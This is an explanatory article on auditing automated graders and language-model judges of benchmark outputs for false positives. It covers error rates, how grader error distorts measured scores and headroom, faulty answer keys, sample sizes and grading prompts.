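# Auditing automated graders of open-ended model outputs for false positives

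## What an automated grader does and what counts as a false positive

An automated grader labels a language model's outputs as acceptable or not, without a person checking each one. Researchers use graders to run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for measuring what a model can do or how it behaves. Some benchmarks are multiple choice, so a few lines of code can compare the model's answers with the key. Others use open-ended tasks, which the model answers in free text. Another language model, called a judge, now usually reads and grades these answers.

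Judges fail some outputs that deserved to pass and pass some that deserved to fail. A wrong pass is a false positive, and it gives the model a higher benchmark score than it earned. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to validate a judge against human judgements on a representative sample. But according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections that don't explicitly account for how unreliable the judge is.

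### One question, from prompt to score

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The model under test receives only the question and writes a reply. The grader, a ChatGPT model with written instructions, then receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and returns one of three grades.

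The grader marks a reply "correct" if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it, so a sentence giving Weghorst's name and the minutes of his goals passes. It marks a reply that contradicts the reference "incorrect", even if the reply hedges, so "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" fails although it includes the right name. It marks "I don't know" as "not attempted". The headline score is the share of all questions graded "correct", so both other grades count as fails in that score. GPT-4o scored 38.2% in 2024. The judge prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, still uses the same three grades but is much shorter.

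A simple program could not do the grader's job here. If it required the exact string "Wout Weghorst", it would fail the reply that adds the minutes. If it searched for that string anywhere in the reply, it would pass the one that also names van Dijk. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. When the set has one member, comparing strings is enough. In mathematics, rules can often establish that two expressions are equal. In ordinary language, a correct answer has too many paraphrases to list.

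Multiple choice avoids this problem by listing one correct answer among several wrong ones and grading only the letter the model picks. But choosing an answer is easier than producing one, so a model can get credit for an answer it could not have written. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options without the questions, and it scored 83% on a version of the TruthfulQA benchmark with two options per question. They also compared multiple-choice results with a rule-based check of written solutions on hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The two agreed poorly, and 85% of the multiple-choice errors were false positives.

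SimpleQA is an easy case because each question has a single short answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science reserves the term "open-ended" for tasks with many acceptable responses, where graders often use a rubric, a written list of criteria. Graders can also check for a behaviour, such as flattery or a refusal, rather than correctness. Errors can be counted the same way in all these cases, as long as someone has already decided what should pass.

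Deciding whether a reply matches the reference answer can be hard even when the answer is a number. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran the original SimpleQA grader ten times on each of a set of replies and read the ones whose grades varied most across runs. In one, the reference answer was that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars per hour, and the model had written 180. They then added an acceptable range to each numerical reference answer where some leeway made sense. For a reference answer of 8,282, a reply of 8,333 failed under the old instruction, which required a match to the last significant figure, but passes under the new range of 8,199 to 8,365. Failing that reply was correct under the old rule but would be an error under the new one, so a grader's error rate means little until the rule behind the trusted labels is fixed.

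### The four outcomes of a verdict

Once the rule is fixed, each output either has the property or lacks it, and the grader either passes or fails it. The table shows the four combinations, with counts for an invented benchmark run of 1,000 outputs, 200 of which have the property.

| | Output has the property | Output lacks the property | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | True positive: 190 | False positive: 120 | 310 |
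| Grader fails it | False negative: 10 | True negative: 680 | 690 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The quantities that describe a grader are ratios of these cells.

- The false-positive rate, α, is the share of outputs lacking the property that the grader passes: 120 / 800 = 0.15. Its complement, 1 − α, is the specificity.
- The false-negative rate, β, is the share of outputs having the property that the grader fails: 10 / 200 = 0.05. Its complement, 1 − β, is the sensitivity.
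- Precision is the share of passes that have the property: 190 / 310 = 0.61.
- Youden's J is 1 − α − β, here 0.80. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that guesses at random has a J of 0. So does one that passes everything, since its α is 1 and its β is 0.

People often confuse α with the share of passes that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. In this benchmark run, α is 120 false positives out of the 800 outputs that should have failed, or 15%. The share of wrong passes is the same 120 out of the 310 outputs that passed, or 39%. So although the grader has a 15% false-positive rate, only 61% of its passes are correct, not 85%.

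The gap is wider still for a judge described in *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), which looks for safety violations in 1,000 labelled outputs, 8.3% of which are violations. Its specificity is 0.85, so α is again 0.15, but its precision is only 0.32, so about two in three of its flags are wrong. Doctors know this problem from screening tests. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* opens with a prostate cancer test that comes back positive for about 86% of patients who have the disease. Readers easily mistake that figure for the chance that a patient with a positive result has the disease.

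The same distinction applies to fails, as SimpleQA shows. To check the data, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and ran the grader on those answers. It failed 56. They read all 56 and found that 15 were mistakes by the grader, so 27% of its fails were wrong. But if the 944 answers it passed were all correct, β, the share of correct answers it failed, was only 15 / 959, or 1.6%. Their estimate of the benchmark's own error rate, around 3%, rests on the stated assumption that the grader produced no false positives. Testing that assumption would have required checking the 944 passes, and they did not report doing so.

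They did read some passes elsewhere, in what they describe as an informal check of 300 replies, 100 for each grade. They disagreed with the grader twice. That is encouraging for short answers with one agreed reference, but they don't break the two disagreements down by grade.

### What "positive" refers to

Published error rates are hard to compare because papers define "positive" differently. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a positive is a correct response. In the example above from Collot and colleagues, it is a violation of a safety policy. One version of the verification prompt in *The Future of Facts* (2026) tells the model to reply "True" when an answer is *incorrect*, so the positive label marks an error.

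The choice of positive class determines whether a lenient grader's errors count as false positives or false negatives. A judge that accepts wrong answers on a factual benchmark commits false positives, but one that passes harmful text commits false negatives if the benchmark counts harmful outputs as positives. Swapping the labels swaps α and β but leaves J unchanged, which is one reason Collot and colleagues prefer J for choosing between judges. The swap does change precision, which would be 680 / 690, or 99%, for the same grader and verdicts if "lacks the property" were the positive class in the table.

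Symbols also vary between papers. In one figure, Collot and colleagues use α for sensitivity and β for the false-positive rate, so a formula copied from their paper needs to be converted to the notation used here. Below, a positive is an output that has the property the grader looks for, whether or not that property is desirable, and α is the rate at which the grader wrongly passes outputs that lack it.

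*Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports results for 14 language models acting as judges on a subjective task with many acceptable answers. The judges often recognised more than 96% of correct outputs, but they typically caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Since "positive" there means a correct output, α was typically above 0.75. A reader who saw only the 96% figure would think these judges excellent. These results come from one kind of task and from models of 2025 or earlier, so they don't give an estimate of α for judges in general.

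### From error rates to the measured pass rate

The number that a benchmark usually yields is the measured pass rate, p, the share of outputs that the grader passes. The number that people want is the true accuracy, θ, the share that really have the property. Two groups of outputs make up the passes. A share θ of all outputs have the property, and the grader passes 1 − β of them. The remaining share, 1 − θ, lack it, and the grader passes α of those. Adding the two gives

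p = (1 − β)θ + α(1 − θ).

Lee et al. and Collot et al. both give this formula, each in their own notation. It gives the average pass rate, and the observed rate on a finite benchmark will vary around that average. With α = 0.15, β = 0.05 and θ = 0.20, the first term is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 and the second is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. The measured pass rate is therefore 0.31, which is 55% above the true rate of 0.20, and about 39% of the passes (0.12 / 0.31) are false positives.

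Collecting the terms in θ gives p = α + Jθ. A model that never succeeds still scores α, and a flawless one scores 1 − β, so all scores in the example fall between 0.15 and 0.95. If α and β stay the same, a true gain of ten points shows up as a gain of eight. With a sensitivity of 96% and an α of 0.75, roughly the figures in *Beyond Consensus*, two models with true accuracies of 20% and 50% would score 79% and 86%, which hides most of the difference between them.

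The harm from false positives depends on the true accuracy, θ. The next table varies θ while keeping α at 0.15 and β at 0.05.

| True accuracy θ | Measured pass rate p | p − θ | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | +0.14 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 0.31 | +0.11 | 39% |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 2% |

When the model is mostly wrong, nearly every output could become a false positive, and there are few correct outputs for the grader to fail by mistake. As the model improves, false positives become less frequent and false negatives more frequent. The two errors cancel where θ equals α / (α + β), which is 0.75 here, and above that point the score is too low. At 0.75 the score is exact, but one pass in twenty is still wrong. Lee and colleagues show the same crossover, also at 0.75, for a worse judge with an α of 0.3 and a β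 of 0.1.

Benchmark designers tend to choose hard questions deliberately, which puts them at the low-θ end of this table, where a given α inflates the score most. Wei and colleagues accepted a question only if at least one of four model answers to it was wrong. Haas and colleagues, cleaning up the same benchmark a year later, discarded questions that every leading model in their filter answered correctly. The 13 models they then tested without search tools had measured accuracies between 10% and 55%. Keeping a benchmark hard leaves room for better models to score higher.

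The formula's weak point is that it takes α and β as given. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* reflects the usual view in medicine that sensitivity and specificity are stable for a given test, while predictive values change with the prevalence of the disease. Stability is less safe to assume for a language model judge, because some wrong answers are much harder to spot than others. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges with a basic prompt reached 96.6% accuracy on a whole benchmark but 61.8% on the part labelled ambiguous. An α measured on one set of outputs may therefore not hold for another, even with the same judge and prompt.

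So an auditor has to estimate the grader's error rates on the outputs being graded. The auditor first examines the task set and checks whether the baseline model's score leaves room for an improvement to show. Next, the auditor studies how the grader reaches its verdicts and which wrong answers tend to get past it, then chooses which verdicts to check and which human labels to check them against. The auditor can use the resulting estimates of α and β to correct the score. If the benchmark compares two conditions, such as a model with and without steering (a change to its internal activations while it runs), the auditor also has to find out whether the grader errs equally often in both.

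## Building the task set and checking that the baseline leaves room for improvement

Each item in a task set has a prompt and something to grade replies against, usually a reference answer or a rubric. If the reference answer is wrong, a grader can follow its instructions exactly and still pass wrong replies. If the task set is too easy or too hard for the baseline (the model or condition that a change should improve on), a real improvement may not show in the score.

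### From candidate prompts to a task set

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 2,500 difficult academic questions. About a quarter are multiple choice and the rest require a short answer. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 experts, who wrote the questions and answers. Leading models tried each question first, and only the questions they got wrong went on to human reviewers. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, about 70,000 attempted submissions yielded some 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Scale AI explains that the reviewers scored questions against a standard rubric and gave the writers feedback, and a second round of review decided which ones to accept. This left 2,700 public questions, which the organisers later cut to 2,500 after outsiders sent in comments and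 some answers proved easy to find online.

Removing questions that models answer correctly keeps a benchmark hard, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong reference answers, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. That leaves 190 sound questions. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones remain, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The faulty share has risen from 5% to about 21%, and reviewers have to catch those errors. This may partly explain why FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. The exam's team partly replicated that finding.

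The reference answer or rubric must define which replies pass before anyone sees the model's output. Short factual questions need a list of acceptable variants and numerical ranges, while longer answers need criteria and a rule for combining them. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of other developers' models, describes two such rules. On GDP.pdf, which asks for free-form answers about long documents, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. On FrontierCode 2.0, a set of coding tasks, some checks are "blocking", and a solution that fails any of these scores zero.

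An item is ambiguous if its prompt has several reasonable readings but the reference answer fits only one of them. Benchmark builders can find such items by having another person answer without seeing the reference answer, as Wei and colleagues did for part of SimpleQA. They should rewrite or discard ambiguous items before they compare any conditions. If they wait until they know which items their preferred model failed, they can unintentionally raise its score.

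### When the answer key is wrong

A grader that compares answers perfectly still gives the wrong verdict if the reference answer is false. For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) had experts examine suspicious questions from nine benchmarks. On one question in the clinical section of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the answer marked correct was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise. It rises, so a model could pass only by giving the false answer. In a Thai exam question about the number of nouns in a passage, scanning software had apparently misread the numeral seven as three. The correct answer was no longer among the options, so every pass on that question was a false positive.

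When the key to a free-text question is wrong, a wrong reply passes only if it repeats the key's error. That rarely happens by chance, but it can happen often if the error is a common misconception or if the model saw the key during training. Wrong keys also limit how high an accurate model can score. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 95%, and any score above 95% must include answers that repeat the key's errors.

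For coding tasks, hidden tests replace the reference answer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, audits SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which a model must add features to existing software without breaking it. An automated filter examined the prompts, the tests and earlier model attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before looking at the automated analysis. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

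Many of the broken tasks had tests that required details the prompt didn't mention, so correct solutions failed. Others had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions could pass. The agent-assisted review found this second fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, about 30 tasks. The engineers chose it as the most common fault for 9.4%, about 69 tasks. Both figures may be too low, because only flagged tasks got a close review and the filter that flagged them relied partly on records of failed attempts, which incomplete solutions don't leave when they pass the tests.

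SWE-bench Pro's top score shows that broken tasks also contribute passes. The best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%). Even if it solved all 531 tasks that the agent-assisted review did not count as broken, at least 56 of its passes came from broken ones. The minimum rises to 105 if we use the engineers' count of broken tasks. Some of these passes may be deserved, since a correct solution can happen to satisfy an overly strict test, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

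### Looking at results item by item

Expert review of every item is expensive, so Truong and colleagues use the pattern of passes and fails to decide which questions to read first. They arrange the results in a matrix with one row per model and one column per question, and enter 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Their argument starts from the habit of reporting only a mean score, which treats that score as a complete summary of a model's ability. If it is complete, and if a model's results on different questions are independent once its ability is fixed, the results follow the Rasch model from educational testing:

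P(model i passes question j) = σ(aᵢ − zⱼ).

Here aᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Under this formula, a more able model is always more likely to pass a question. So across models, no question should correlate negatively with another, and every question should correlate positively with the total score. A wrong answer key can easily break this pattern by making strong models fail a question that weak models pass.

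They compute three statistics for each question: its average correlation with the other questions, a "scalability coefficient" that measures whether those relationships exceed chance, and its correlation with the total score. They ranked questions by the first statistic, and experts read the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark. In the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. A negative correlation doesn't prove that a question is faulty, because a benchmark may test several skills, and a model can be strong in one and weak in another.

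The same paper also tried using a language model for the first round of review. OpenAI's o1 was given the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, along with their answer keys and some sample responses. Human inspection found about 30 of the 100 questions invalid, and 98% of those the model flagged were invalid. About 28 of the 30 (93.3%) had grading faults, one was ambiguous, and one had a wrong answer key. On a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

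The grading faults that the paper describes in GSM8K are false negatives, so we can infer little about α from the figure of 28 in 100. The figure does show how much a crude grader can lower the highest achievable score. The safety benchmark AIR-Bench provided an example closer to a false positive. One of its prompts used Australian slang to ask for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, to see whether models would write a negative stereotype. Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds did better, passing because they had misunderstood the request.

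Correlations are less useful when the grader is lenient to every model. If every model passes an item, its column contains only ones, and the item looks easy. The method also requires results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. The Stanford AIMS Lab's matrix for Humanity's Last Exam covers only 19 models and 1,792 questions, with 39% of the cells filled.

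A team comparing two versions of one model has few rows of data, but it can still run the baseline several times on each prompt and list the pass rate for every item. Items the baseline always passes can't show an improvement. If the baseline never passes an item, the item is either hard or faulty, and someone has to read the outputs to find out which.

### How grader error narrows the scale

The grader's mistakes limit the room for improvement even when every item is sound. As the previous section showed, the measured pass rate is p = α + Jθ, so with α = 0.15 and β = 0.05 all scores lie between 0.15 and 0.95. The headroom is the distance from the baseline's score to the top of that range:

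(1 − β) − p = J(1 − θ).

The grader therefore shrinks the headroom by the same factor J as the gains. A baseline with a true accuracy of 0.92 scores 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.92 = 0.886. A flawless model would score only 6.4 points higher, although a reader might think 11.4 points remain.

When the baseline gives correct outputs on about 184 of 200 prompts, many of the remaining fails are grader errors. The grader fails about 9 of the correct outputs and about 14 of the 16 incorrect ones. So around 40% of the fails are outputs that were already correct, and improving the model can't remove these errors.

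OpenAI faced a similar question with SWE-bench Verified, the predecessor of SWE-bench Pro, as it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the models or the tests were limiting it. OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model whose correct solutions failed on all of those tasks could score at most about 84%, which would leave about 3 points of headroom above the best score instead of 19.

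### How many prompts a comparison needs

Whether the remaining headroom is enough depends on the number of prompts. Statistical power is the chance that a real gain of a given size produces a statistically significant difference. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each condition answers its own set of n prompts once, the smallest gain d that meets this standard is approximately

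d = 2.8 × √{[p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / n},

where p′ = p + d is the improved score. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. The table applies this to four baselines with 200 prompts per condition and the same grader as before.

| Baseline's true accuracy | Measured score | Headroom, in points | Smallest detectable gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.166 | 78.4 | 11.6 |
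| 0.50 | 0.550 | 40.0 | 13.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.790 | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| 0.92 | 0.886 | 6.4 | 7.4 |

For the strongest baseline, the smallest detectable gain is larger than the headroom. A common shortcut, which uses the baseline's variance for both conditions, gives an even larger minimum, 8.9 points. Even a flawless model would show a significant improvement over this baseline in only about 65% of experiments, so a null result would provide almost no evidence about whether the change worked.

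More prompts make an improvement easier to detect, but grader error increases the number needed. With a perfect grader, detecting a true improvement from 92% to 96%, which halves the model's errors, would take about 550 prompts per condition. The grader in the example shrinks the four-point gain to 3.2 points and adds its own noise, so detecting the same improvement would take about 1,350.

Many current benchmarks are much smaller. The nine in Artificial Analysis' main index in October 2026 range from 40 tasks to 3,000. At a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 15 points for one run of 40 tasks and about 2 for one run of 3,000. Artificial Analysis runs its 40-task physics benchmark five times, which could cut the margin to as little as 7 points if results on the same task vary a lot between runs. If each task gets the same result every time, the margin stays at 15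 because the benchmark still samples only 40 tasks.

### Running both conditions on the same prompts

A paired comparison gives both conditions the same prompts. Prompts that pass in both or fail in both don't affect the difference, so the test uses only those whose verdict changed. Suppose the baseline passes 177 of 200 prompts and the new condition passes 183. An unpaired test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.32. But if the six extra passes are the only changes, the paired p-value is the probability that all six would go the same way by chance, which is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.03.

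The result is weaker if some verdicts also changed in the other direction. With nine prompts gained and three lost, the net gain is still six, but the p-value rises to about 0.15. Random variation in the model's outputs or the grader's verdicts causes changes like these, so an evaluator should report both counts, not only the net gain.

Published leaderboards often give only a score and a margin of error for each model. In June 2026, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* also reported scores on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of office tasks for AI agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 45.0%, with margins of 3.9 and 4.1 points. If these are 95% margins and the two results are independent, the difference has a margin of about 5.7 points, larger than the 4.6-point gap. A task-by-task comparison might show which model is better, but readers can't make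 one from the totals.

Pairing the baseline and the new condition by prompt makes smaller gains detectable but doesn't add headroom. A flawless model still scores 0.95 with this grader, and the measured gain is still the true gain multiplied by J. If the grader wrongly passed the baseline's answer to a prompt, a correct answer from the new condition can't add a pass on that prompt.

### When the baseline is near the floor

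A very weak baseline leaves plenty of room for improvement, but false positives can hide its first gains. With the same grader, a model that succeeds on 2% of prompts scores 16.6%, and about 89% of its passes are wrong, so readers could mistake the score for real skill. If the model's true accuracy triples to 6%, its score rises only to 19.8%. Detecting that gain in an unpaired comparison would take about 370 prompts per condition with a perfect grader and about 2,280 with this one. Grader error therefore multiplies the required sample by about 6, compared with about 2.5 for an improvement of the same size from 92% to 96%.

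Low scores make models hard to compare even when graders make few mistakes. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* notes that most models did poorly at the exam's release, so small differences in their accuracy were not meaningful. Its ranking counts one model as better than another only if their 95% intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise scores, this rule requires a gap about 40% larger than an ordinary test at the 5% level does.

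For some benchmarks a lower score is better, for example when the grader flags harmful replies. False positives then limit how far the score can fall. If 2% of the baseline's replies are harmful, removing all of them lowers the measured rate only from 16.6% to 15%, and the remaining 15% is all false positives.

### How quickly headroom disappears

A benchmark that suits today's baseline may be too easy for next year's. *Humanity's Last Exam* was introduced as a response to older benchmarks such as MMLU, on which leading models already scored above 90%. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, scored 13.4% on Scale AI's text-only version of the exam. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with 55.5% on 2,158 text-only questions. Different organisations ran the two tests, so their methods could explain part of the 42-point difference,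 but it is too large for that to be the main cause.

The share of questions still unanswered overstates how much room for improvement was left, because human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science, and some of the answer keys are wrong, though nobody knows exactly how many. In September 2026 the exam's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis now uses it in its main index and lists the original exam among its legacy tests. By November the best published score on HLE-Diamond was already 80.2%.

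Replacing easy tests with harder ones temporarily restores room for improvement. VentureBeat reported that when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index as version 4.0, top models scored 50 or below on the new scale. The index has since reached version 5.0. But scores on a new set of tasks can't be compared with earlier ones, and the new answer keys and rubrics need to be checked from scratch.

Another option is to keep the tasks and score them more strictly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four similar prompts. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, which left almost no room for improvement. When a family counted only if the model consistently answered all four prompts correctly across repeated attempts, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

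Grader errors accumulate under such rules. Suppose a model gets credit for a task only if all four attempts pass, and the grader from the earlier examples errs independently on each. A model that is always wrong would almost never get credit, but a flawless model would score only 0.95⁴, or 81%. Some benchmarks instead give credit if any of four attempts passes. A flawless model then scores almost 100%, but a model that is always wrong scores 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%.

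## How graders reach a verdict and why they pass wrong answers

To reject a wrong answer, a grader needs information that conflicts with it, so the false positives a grader produces depend on the information it has. A string-matching program has only the reference answer to compare against. A language model judge can also draw on what it learned in training, which helps it recognise a paraphrase but can lead it to accept a mistake it would make itself.

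### Matching text by rule

The simplest grader is a program that compares a reply with the reference answer or searches it for set phrases. It returns a pass or a fail and always gives the same verdict on the same text. This rigidity can greatly reduce accuracy. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule-based mathematics checker on VerifyBench, a public test for graders that have a reference answer. The checker was right 67% of the time, while OpenAI's o1 model was right 95.7%.

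Searching for the reference answer anywhere in a reply can also pass a wrong answer, as in the van Dijk example. One remedy is to extract the final answer first and compare only that. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes an extraction prompt for a language model that doesn't see the reference answer. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not solve the question, judge correctness, or infer a reference answer" and the rule that "a quoted, hypothetical, or negated option is not a commitment". Hiding the reference answer matters because a model that has seen it could extract it from a reply that mentions it but never gives it as the final answer.

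Programs can also look for a behaviour. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) uses altered questions to test whether models notice that something they were told is wrong. One set of patterns detects replies that say the question can't be answered, and another detects replies that answer it anyway. When the researchers read 40 sampled replies, they found a gap in the second set, which had missed 21.3% of the relevant replies for one kind of item and 4.0% for the other. They corrected the rule and rescored every reply. This is easy with a program but much harder with a judge, because a judge's faults aren't written down anywhere. The researchers call their 40 readings a sanity check, since 40 are too few to establish the error rate for each kind of item.

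### Comparing a reply with a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer works like SimpleQA's grader, but usually has two labels instead of three. The prompt in *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of short factual questions, is typical. The judge identifies the final answer in the reply, compares it with the reference and prints 1 or 0. A reply passes if it "contains the same factual answer as" the reference. Worked examples with the reference "May" show that a reply with a different month, or no month, should fail.

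Small differences in the wording of a grading prompt change which wrong answers pass. The *MSQA* prompt allows extra information as long as "the core answer is correct", so a reply that names the right person but adds a false date might pass. Zhao and colleagues' prompt for general-purpose judges is stricter about doubtful cases and requires a "NO" if the solution is "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". They also tested Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics grader whose prompt states that the reference answer is "ALWAYS correct" and that an almost correct answer should fail.

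Sometimes the pass rule has to vary from one prompt to the next. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to grade replies to 1,617 questions of three types. The first type has one correct answer. The second accepts any of several, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out information the model needs, so a reply passes only if it asks for clarification. A judge that applied the first type's rule to every question would pass lucky guesses on the third type and fail replies that asked for clarification.

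Under-specified answers are a common source of disagreement. *Judging the Judges* (2024), which *Beyond Consensus* cites as earlier evidence that judges are too lenient, gave its human annotators a rule for them. If the reference is "December 20", "December" is incorrect, but "December 20, in Paris" is correct unless the extra detail is wrong. A judge can easily pass "December" because nothing in it contradicts the reference.

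The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, made the opposite error. Two of the researchers checked its verdicts on GPT-4o's answers. The judge and the researchers agreed on accepting 61.2% of the answers and rejecting 27.1%. The judge alone accepted 0.9%, and the researchers alone accepted 10.8%. This gives an α of 0.9 / 28.0, or about 3%, and a β of 10.8 / 72.0, or 15%. The judge sometimes failed factually consistent but under-specified answers that these researchers would have passed. Under the annotation rule in *Judging the Judges*, some of those fails would have been correct.

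Strictness also varies widely between graders of mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on graders used in training, concludes that model-based graders lean towards accepting answers. One language model produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. But AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Researchers had made those wrong responses by corrupting correct ones, so AceMath-7B-RM could accept a larger share of the mistakes that models make naturally.

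### Scoring against a rubric

Long answers rarely match a reference closely enough to compare directly, so the judge scores them against criteria. It may return a verdict on each criterion or a single overall score. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, an answer passes only if the judge marks all ten as met, and the judge errs independently on each with the earlier rates of α = 0.15 and β = 0.05. An answer that meets nine criteria would pass 0.95⁹ × 0.15, or about 9%, of the time. One that meets five would almost never pass, so false positives under this rule are mostly near misses. If the benchmark instead awards one point per criterion, the answer that meets five would get 5 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.15, or 5.5 points on average.

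Judges may also reward an answer for looking like a good one. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, checks for this. Three judges from different developers each score an essay using the case and a reference solution, and the essay receives the median score. For every case, the judges also score three control answers: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. The solution to the different case has the style and vocabulary of a good legal answer, and the repeated facts have the right names and events. Neither solves the case, so a high score for either would reveal a false positive without anyone having to label an essay.

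### Judging without a reference

A judge without a reference answer receives only the question and the reply, so it may pass a fluent wrong answer if it can't work out the right one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on replies to 5,000 prompts. The judges' ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale. If an evaluator counts a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 as a pass, such a judge will pass most replies.

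Newer models still have this problem. *JEV-as-a-Judge* includes a test on 200 general replies, half of which human annotators had labelled as containing invented claims. Without a reference, GPT-5.4 scored 56.0% (95% interval 49.0% to 62.5%), compared with 50% for guessing. According to the paper, free prose requires the judge to assess several claims at once.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) shows when a judge can do without a reference. Finance professionals wrote 160 challenging questions with worked answers, each of which took about an hour to create and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 replies. Three people labelled each reply, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers then removed replies without a clear consensus, which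 left 1,036.

Five of the six models then graded these replies under three conditions: with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with an expert's answer as the reference. The researchers measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They separated the questions the judge had itself answered correctly from those it had answered wrongly.

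| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Expert's answer | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

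The margins of error are between 0.05 and 0.14, so small differences in the table mean little. But without a reference, no judge's agreement exceeded 0.18 on questions it had answered wrongly, and an expert's answer raised agreement to at least 0.56. Although Qwen 2.5 7B is a much weaker model than GPT-4o, it did better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o did with no reference.

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that humans can check model-written references instead of writing their own. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its answers gave a κ of 0.61 across the five judges after humans verified them, compared with 0.69 for expert answers and 0.46 for no reference. Checking takes less work than writing, but the checker still has to know the right answer.

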